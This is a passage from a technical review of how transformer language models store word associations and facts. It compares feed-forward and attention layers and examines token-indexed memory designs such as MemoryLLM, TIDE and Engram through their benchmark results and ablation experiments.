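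To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analysed the first training step of a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer. If the generic character follows the trigger with probability $\alpha$ and there are $N$ other characters, this step gives the generic character a lead proportional to $\alpha$ in the feed-forward output but only to $\alpha/N$ in the attention output. The number of sequences needed for a reliable signal barely depends on $N$ for the feed-forward layer but grows in proportion to $N$ for attention. The feed-forward layer receives the trigger's vector directly, whereas untrained attention averages over the whole text, so the trigger is only a small part of what its value matrix receives.

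The same argument suggests that the feed-forward layers would learn to predict "of" after "archive" early in training, since "archive" alone is enough to predict it. The proof explains only the storage of associations with the current token. Chen and colleagues expect the idea to extend to context that attention has already added to the vector, but they didn't prove this.

A similar pattern appears in Pythia-1B. After "Madrid is located in", the model gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. Keeping only the strongest directions of a feed-forward weight matrix lowered the probability of "the" to 2.7% and raised that of "Spain" to 30.0%. During training, "the" became likely after about ten steps, long before the right answers did on this task and a similar one.

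This is good evidence that feed-forward layers in Pythia promote common continuations. It is weaker evidence about facts, because although the model still predicted "Spain" without the removed directions, the remaining feed-forward weights could have supplied it. In other models, the removed directions seem to hold more than generic words. On a benchmark of mathematical word problems, the same kind of simplification raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7% to 46.1% when the prompt contained one worked example, but lowered it from 56.0% to 53.8% when it contained eight.

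### Training without some of the parts

Attention layers can also store associations. When Chen and colleagues trained a model without feed-forward layers, it stored the generic association in an attention value matrix. Allen-Zhu and Li removed every feed-forward layer from their GPT-2-style models, and after 1,000 exposures to each fact the models still held about 2 bits per parameter, the same as with those layers. They had fewer parameters, so they held less in total unless they were made wider or deeper.

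The result changed when training was shortened to 100 exposures. Removing the feed-forward layers then lowered capacity per parameter by a factor of more than 1.5, although shrinking them to a quarter of their size made almost no difference. Feed-forward layers thus seem to help a model learn facts from fewer examples, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' gradient analysis. Most facts in ordinary training text are rare, so this advantage could lead a model to store many of them in feed-forward layers even though the attention layers have room for them.

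In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze parts of small Llama-style models at their random starting values and trained the rest. One task was to memorise about 262,000 random pairs, each carrying 9 bits of information. Another was to look up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs given in the prompt.

| What the researchers froze | Pairs memorised | Bits per trainable parameter | Accuracy of lookup in the prompt |
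|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 2.98 | 100% |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 1.13 | 100% |
| Query and key matrices | 69% | 2.25 | 97% |
| The whole attention pattern | 67% | 2.18 | 11% |

In the last row's model, each position mixes in the others with the same random weights for every text. This model can still memorise two thirds of the pairs, but it can't look up an answer in the prompt. A model with frozen feed-forward layers can look up the answer but memorises less. Freezing either the attention or the feed-forward layers lowered storage per parameter, so Dong and colleagues conclude that the two work together in memorisation but that feed-forward layers contribute more. The first row may understate the full model's capacity, because that model had memorised every pair it was given.

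The 1.13 bits measured with frozen feed-forward layers are hard to compare directly with the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured without any, because a frozen layer still adds random output to the residual stream, and the tasks and training schedules differed. Random pairs test only memorisation, and Dong and colleagues do not claim to have located any particular fact in a language model.

On ordinary text, freezing the query and key matrices did modest damage, raising the logarithm of perplexity from 2.78 to 3.07 on Wikipedia articles and from 3.05 to 3.16 on educational web pages. Fixing the whole attention pattern raised it much more, to 3.73 and 4.08.

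Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, tested where in the network feed-forward layers are most useful. They trained Llama-style models with 285 million to 1.2 billion parameters on educational web pages. In each variant, they removed the feed-forward layers at some depths and enlarged the others to keep the total number of parameters the same.

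Putting all the feed-forward parameters in 10–30% of the blocks made the models worse on nearly every test. Putting them in the middle 70% of the blocks slightly improved the average score at every model size, by 1.3–3.8% relative to the standard design. On questions about facts, the largest model improved by 3.1%, which is only about 0.6 percentage points because its baseline accuracy was 19.6%. When Ikeda and colleagues trained for longer, the smallest model kept its average gain of 3–4%, but the largest model's average gain nearly disappeared.

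Models can do without feed-forward layers at both ends. In the 12-layer model, putting feed-forward layers in 70% of the blocks worked best when the first two and last two blocks had only attention. That model had no counterpart to GPT-2 small's first feed-forward layer, which works almost as a second embedding table, yet it did slightly better than the standard design. Later layers can evidently learn what the missing ones would have learned, if they are trained that way from the start. In the finished GPT-2 small, later blocks depend on what the first block has added to the representation of "archive", even though a differently built model could have stored that information elsewhere.

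## Models built with memories indexed by token

A model's design limits where training can store information about a word such as "archive". Some researchers have designed models with storage indexed by token, usually a table with a row for each token or short sequence of tokens. The performance of these models suggests how much of a feed-forward layer's work such a table can do.

### Feed-forward layers that receive only the token

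MemoryLLM, by Jaiswal and colleagues at Apple, is the strictest of these designs. Its attention layers work as usual, but every feed-forward layer receives the token's starting vector $e_t$ instead of the residual stream. At a position with token $t$, block $\ell$ computes

$$x^{(\ell+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(x^{(\ell)}) + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(e_t).$$

After training, one can run the feed-forward layers once for each of the 128,256 vocabulary entries, store the outputs in a table and discard the layers' weights. In the largest model, which has 1.2 billion parameters, the row for "archive" contains 24 vectors, one per layer, with 2,048 numbers each. The table takes up 12.6 GB.

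Feed-forward layers with only about 800 million parameters generate all of the table's roughly 6.3 billion numbers, so the rows can't be independent records. Compressing each layer's table to half its rank halved the storage and raised perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, only from 18.9 to 19.6.

The next table compares models after 50 billion tokens of training. The active parameter counts exclude the feed-forward weights that a lookup table can replace.

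| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.93 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 |
| Conventional | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 |

At the same total size, MemoryLLM's perplexity is 12% higher than the conventional model's. Even the MemoryLLM version with 1.2 billion parameters does worse than the conventional model with 737 million. But the smaller MemoryLLM beats a conventional model with slightly more active parameters, so the tables are useful. The comparison doesn't include a model with the same attention layers and no tables, which would show how much the tables contribute.

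Jaiswal and colleagues also tested a compromise, Flex-MemoryLLM. It moves up to three eighths of each block's feed-forward parameters into a module that receives the ordinary residual stream, and keeps the rest as a table indexed by token. With three eighths moved, the largest version came close to a conventional model of the same total size after training on 150 billion tokens.

They describe the added module as linear. A linear module has no threshold, so it can't respond only when a token and a topic occur together, as a context-keyed cell can. The small remaining gap might therefore mean that MemoryLLM mostly lacked general processing of context rather than a large store of knowledge about particular words in particular contexts.

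### Which abilities depend on the tables

To find out what the tables contribute, Jaiswal and colleagues multiplied every feed-forward output in the largest MemoryLLM by a factor between 0.5 and 1. They sorted the tests into ones that mostly require recall and ones that mostly require reasoning, and concluded that weakening the tables hurts recall more. These are some of their results, with the score expected from guessing added:

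| Test | Their category | Full contribution | Half contribution | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | recall | 36.1% | 10.9% | about 0% |
| ARC-Easy | recall | 51.6% | 31.7% | about 25% |
| HellaSwag | reasoning | 37.2% | 33.0% | 25% |
| PIQA | reasoning | 70.2% | 68.0% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | reasoning | 52.3% | 50.1% | 50% |
| BoolQ | reasoning | 62.1% | 61.3% | about 62% |

The LAMBADA score fell by 70% and the BoolQ score by 1%, but neither result is good evidence for this conclusion. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages where people can guess the word from the whole text but not from the last sentence alone. It depends heavily on broad context, so it is an odd test of recall of stored knowledge. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and always answering "yes" scores about 62%. The model's score was already close to that, so it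 had almost no room to fall. The WinoGrande score also had almost no room to fall.

ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, is a better example of recall. The part of the score above chance fell by about 75% on ARC-Easy, 35% on HellaSwag and 11% on PIQA. The two categories therefore still differ, but by less than the LAMBADA and BoolQ figures suggest.

The test format may also explain some of the difference. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the exact word from the whole vocabulary, while in most of the other tests it only compares a few given answers. Halving every feed-forward output puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and small errors may be more likely to spoil an exact prediction than a comparison. Perplexity on WikiText-2, which also depends on predicting exact words, rose from 24.3 to 53.7.

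Removing a single layer's table from MemoryLLM did the most damage in the first few layers and little in the middle ones. In the small conventional models that Oskin measured, the token also influences the first feed-forward layers most. However, every layer in MemoryLLM adds to the same stream a vector that depends only on the token, so later tables may repeat what earlier ones have supplied.

### Supplying the token again at every layer

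*TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026), a later design from Apple, adds 2 to 24 extra embedding tables that supplement the feed-forward layers instead of replacing their input. At each layer, a small router uses the current vector to compute a weighted mix of the token's rows in these tables, and the model adds this mix to the residual stream along with the ordinary feed-forward output. The router can also give weight to an empty row, which reduces the tables' contribution.

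To justify this design, the paper first claims that a standard transformer looks up a token once and that the token's identity is then "permanently discarded". If two tokens occur in the same context, such as "1847" and "1849" in a sentence about history, attention adds nearly the same information to both, and their vectors may become almost identical. The paper calls this contextual collapse.

A feed-forward layer can't easily separate such vectors again. If its output changes by at most $L$ times the change in its input, two inputs at a distance $\delta$ give outputs at most $L\delta$ apart. Suppose the correct outputs for the two tokens differ by $C$. Then the error on at least one token is at least

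$$\frac{C - L\delta}{2}.$$

For example, if $C$ is 10, $L$ is 20 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the outputs can differ by at most 2, so one of them must be off by at least 4. A table has no such limit because its rows for the two tokens can differ by any amount.

The inequality is correct, but whether it constrains a real model depends on $L$ and $\delta$. Jaiswal and colleagues give no value for $L$ in their trained models. As evidence for a small $\delta$, they measured the distance between the vectors of paired tokens in otherwise identical sentences. In a conventional model with a billion parameters, this distance stayed close to zero in most layers and grew only near the output.

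These distances don't establish a collapse, because the measure doesn't correct for the length of the vectors. Two vectors of length 1 at right angles are 1.4 apart, while two of length 100 with only one degree between them are 1.7 apart. The model rescales the vectors before they reach a feed-forward layer, so the layer would receive very different inputs from the first pair and nearly identical inputs from the second. If the vectors in the residual stream are short in early layers and long in late ones, raw distance will be small in early layers even when the tokens are easy to tell apart.

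The increase near the output also counts against the claim that token identity is lost. Two sentences that differ in one token have identical vectors at all earlier positions, so any difference at that token's position in a late layer must come from a difference at the same position in the layer before, and so on back to the embedding table. If an earlier layer had erased the distinction, no later layer could restore it.

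The residual stream also carries the starting vector forward unless some layer cancels it. Dooms and Wilhelm found traces of the current token at every layer, though the last piece of a split word may be an exception. Later layers may therefore still have access to the token's embedding, even though an ordinary model looks it up only once.

An experiment on TIDE supports this. Removing the table's contribution at any one layer from 4 to 12 raised perplexity by less than about 2%, but removing it at the first layer raised perplexity more than tenfold. Jaiswal and colleagues infer that token information added in early layers persists in the residual stream for several layers. The starting vector enters the same stream, so it should be able to persist too.

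A billion-parameter model with TIDE's 24 extra tables averaged 63.7 on eight tests, compared with 61.4 without them. BoolQ accounts for nearly half of this gain, and on the other seven tests the average rises from 61.4 to 62.8. The tables also add about 6.3 billion numbers to the model, and there is no conventional model of the same total size for comparison.

The results better fit another part of the argument, that rare tokens get little training because an embedding row changes only when its token appears in a training batch. With eight tables, the loss fell by 0.70 on the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.07 on the most frequent tenth. In the last layer, the router gave the empty row 53% of the weight for the rarest tokens and 89% for the most frequent ones. Extra storage indexed by token therefore seems to help most with words that a model has rarely seen.

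### Tables that context can adjust

Some designs use a table for part of the feed-forward computation. STEM, according to *FactorEngram* (2026), replaces one of the two values that a gated layer computes for each hidden neuron. If $u_t$ is the table's row for token $t$, the layer becomes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \big(\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \odot u_t\big)\, W_2 .$$

The table is indexed by token, but what the layer retrieves from it depends on the context. The row for "archive" contains one number per memory cell, and the vector $x$, which includes the context, determines how much each number counts. Suppose the row activates one cell that promotes "documents" and another that promotes "files". In a text about software, the gate could suppress the first cell and keep the second active.

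Mixture of Lookup Experts (MoLE) does something similar with whole vectors. During training, most of its experts receive only the token's starting vector, so each of these experts can be converted to a lookup table afterward. A router then weights their outputs based on the context. "Archive" has one stored vector per expert, much as it would have several sense vectors in a Backpack model. Jaiswal and colleagues point out in describing MemoryLLM that MoLE also relies on a shared expert with ordinary, context-dependent input. MoLE's results therefore don't show that lookups alone are enough.

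Per-layer embeddings, which Google used in its Gemma 3n models in 2025, are a simpler addition. Each layer has its own small vector for every token, and the residual stream controls how much of that vector the layer adds.

### Engram and short sequences of tokens

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University, 2026) introduced Engram, a module whose memories are indexed by two or three consecutive tokens instead of one. At "archive" in "unzip the archive", Engram looks up the entries for "the archive" and "unzip the archive". "Internet Archive" and "zip archive" have their own entries, as does "archivist" if the tokenizer splits it into "archiv" and "ist".

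Engram is therefore not token-keyed in the strict sense, because an entry depends on the word's immediate neighbours. It resembles the early layers of an ordinary model, which assemble names and split words from their parts. The lookup has three steps:

1. Merge tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 by 23%.
2. Convert each sequence into row numbers with eight hash functions, each of which has its own table. Two sequences may share a row in one table but will rarely do so in all eight.
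3. Join the retrieved rows into one vector $m$, and scale its contribution by a gate that depends on the context.

If $h$ is the current vector in the residual stream, the gate is

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot \mathrm{norm}(mW_K)}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Engram adds $\alpha\, mW_V$ to the stream, after a small further step that mixes in nearby positions.

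Cheng and colleagues give two reasons for the gate: unrelated sequences can share a row, and many words have several meanings. "The archive" retrieves the same rows in a novel about a historian and in a software manual, and the gate can close when the retrieved content doesn't fit. But the gate is a single number, so it can only strengthen or weaken the whole vector. If the rows for "the archive" mix both senses, the gate can't pass one and block the other, and later layers still have to resolve the ambiguity. The model in the paper has four parallel residual streams with separate gates, but all four receive the same retrieved content.

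In a 12-layer model, a single Engram module worked best at the second layer, where the loss was 1.770, compared with 1.808 without a table. At the first layer, $h$ is only the starting vector, but by the second, one round of attention has given the gate some context. A deeper lookup has more context but comes too late to save the early layers work.

The second layer's advantage may not hold for all models. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports tests on Alibaba's Qwen models that placed a single lookup at depths from layer 1 to layer 25. No range of depths was consistently best. The designers chose layer 2 partly because the computer can fetch the rows while it computes the first layer.

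### How much a table can replace

At each position, a mixture-of-experts model leaves most of its experts unused. Cheng and colleagues tested how to divide this spare capacity between experts and a table, keeping the total size and the computation per token constant. Moving 20–25% of it to the table worked best. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.725 to 1.711. With about 60% in the table, the model did about as well as with experts alone, and with more than that it did worse.

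They then trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters each, one with 72 routed experts per layer and one with 55 experts and a table. The model with the table scored 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 1.9 points higher on TriviaQA and 0.2 on PopQA, which both test factual recall. If the table mainly stored facts, the largest gains should have been on the factual tests.

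Cheng and colleagues suggest that with the table, the early layers don't need to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more layers for other computation. In support, the vectors at the ends of names in layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those in about layer 12 of the model without a table.

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained their own versions of Engram. With 2.8 billion parameters, the average score on nine tests was 52.4 with Engram and 52.0 without it. With 0.92 billion parameters, the average was 45.0 with Engram and 45.6 without it. The lower average was due entirely to BoolQ, and Engram was slightly ahead on the other eight tests.

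Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, measured how large an ordinary model has to be to match one with a table. Kocur trained Chorus, a related design that looks up single tokens, pairs and triples, on Polish texts printed before 1918. With tables about as large as the rest of the model, Chorus matched an ordinary model 1.34 times its size at 16 million parameters and 1.16 times its size at 349 million, not counting the tables. Each table parameter therefore replaced at most about a third of an ordinary one. Larger tables helped more, but with diminishing returns. With about a billion parameters in its tables, a 47-million-parameter model gained about twice as much as with tables of its own size, but each table parameter replaced only 0.03 of an ordinary one. The model still predicted text worse than an ordinary model with 107 million parameters.

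Kocur also found that tuning the learning rate separately for models with and without tables reduced the tables' advantage by 34–54%. The MemoryLLM and TIDE experiments used the same settings for both kinds of model, so their comparisons may also be skewed, though Kocur's result doesn't show in which direction for MemoryLLM.

### Tables in released models

By late 2026, companies had built such tables into large released models. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes Engram tables with 196 billion parameters, and vLLM's deployment guide, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, lists 552 billion for the rest of the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table, and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives its size.

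| Model | Parameters in tables | Other parameters | Length of sequences looked up | Blocks with a lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | 2–4 tokens | 2 and 15 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 billion | 125 billion | 2–3 tokens | 2 |

The tables account for 26% of all parameters in the first model and 29% in the second, slightly more than the share that worked best in Cheng and colleagues' tests. *NGM* (2026) also lists LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, among models with learned memories for tokens or short sequences. The DeepSeek and Qwen tables have no rows for single tokens, which the ordinary embedding table already covers.

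*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how the gate works in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was smallest at "The" (0.035) and largest at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers" (0.20 to 0.26). It was generally larger for rare sequences than for common ones.

Context also changed the gate for the same row. Chen and colleagues found that in block 15, the sum of the squared gates at "a good" was 57 times as high in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason". For a typical row in that block, the sum was at least 4.3 times as high in the most strongly gated tenth of lookups as in the weakest tenth, compared with 2.0 times in block 2. Context evidently matters more to the deeper lookup. But these comparisons don't separate different senses of a word from other differences in context, so they don't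 test whether the gate resolves polysemy.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues set Engram's output to zero in their trained 26.7-billion-parameter model to find out what the table contributes. The model's scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their original values, with the largest relative drop on TriviaQA. Its scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the supplied text, stayed at 81–93% of their original values.

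They caution that the model always ran with its table in training, so the other layers came to depend on the table's output. Removing it could therefore cause errors unrelated to the missing content, especially in tasks that combine several abilities. For this reason, they discuss only the two kinds of test where the effect was clearest. General disruption alone is unlikely to explain the result, since the model retained much of its reading comprehension.

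The loss of factual recall still has two possible explanations. The table may hold the facts, or it may mainly help the model recognise names, while the experts hold the facts. In the second case, a model without the table might not recognise "The Pianoplayers" well enough to retrieve its author from the experts. Reading comprehension would suffer less in either case, because the model can find the answer in the text.

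The released DeepSeek model shows the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that zeroing the model's tables lowered its PopQA score from 52.4% to about 15.6%. The model still wrote well-formed answers, but with the wrong facts.

Chen and colleagues also compressed the rows to about one bit per number, a milder change that is less likely to disrupt the rest of the model. The score fell by 3.9 points overall, by 6.2 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 points for the most popular quarter. When they used the compressed rows only to compute the gates, the score didn't fall, so the loss came from the retrieved content. For "The Pianoplayers", the model with compressed rows named Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. Precise table entries are therefore important for rare facts, though this experiment can't distinguish a stored fact from a stored name either.

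### From designed models to ordinary ones

A model with a token table shows what training can do with the table, which may differ from what training does without one. Of the two 26.7-billion-parameter models, the one with a table scored 50.7% on TriviaQA, and would score only about 15% with the table switched off. The one without a table scored 48.8%, so an ordinary model can learn most of the same facts. The ablation doesn't show where the ordinary model stores them.

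The same objection applies to MemoryLLM. Its feed-forward layers are indexed by token because the token is their only input, so finding token-level knowledge in them is not evidence that ordinary layers store it the same way. Because these layers receive no context, the attention layers must also do all the processing that depends on it, and may learn to do things they wouldn't do in an ordinary model.

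MemoryLLM's 12% higher perplexity is some evidence that feed-forward layers in ordinary models use context, which agrees with the direct measurements on GPT-2-style models. If every feed-forward layer in a conventional model effectively ignored context, restricting its input to the token should raise perplexity only slightly.

In a conventional model, a later feed-forward layer can build on what earlier ones have computed about the token, whereas each MemoryLLM layer starts again from the embedding. Losing this step-by-step processing could matter even for knowledge that depends on the token alone, and it may explain part of the gap. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much conventional feed-forward layers use context.
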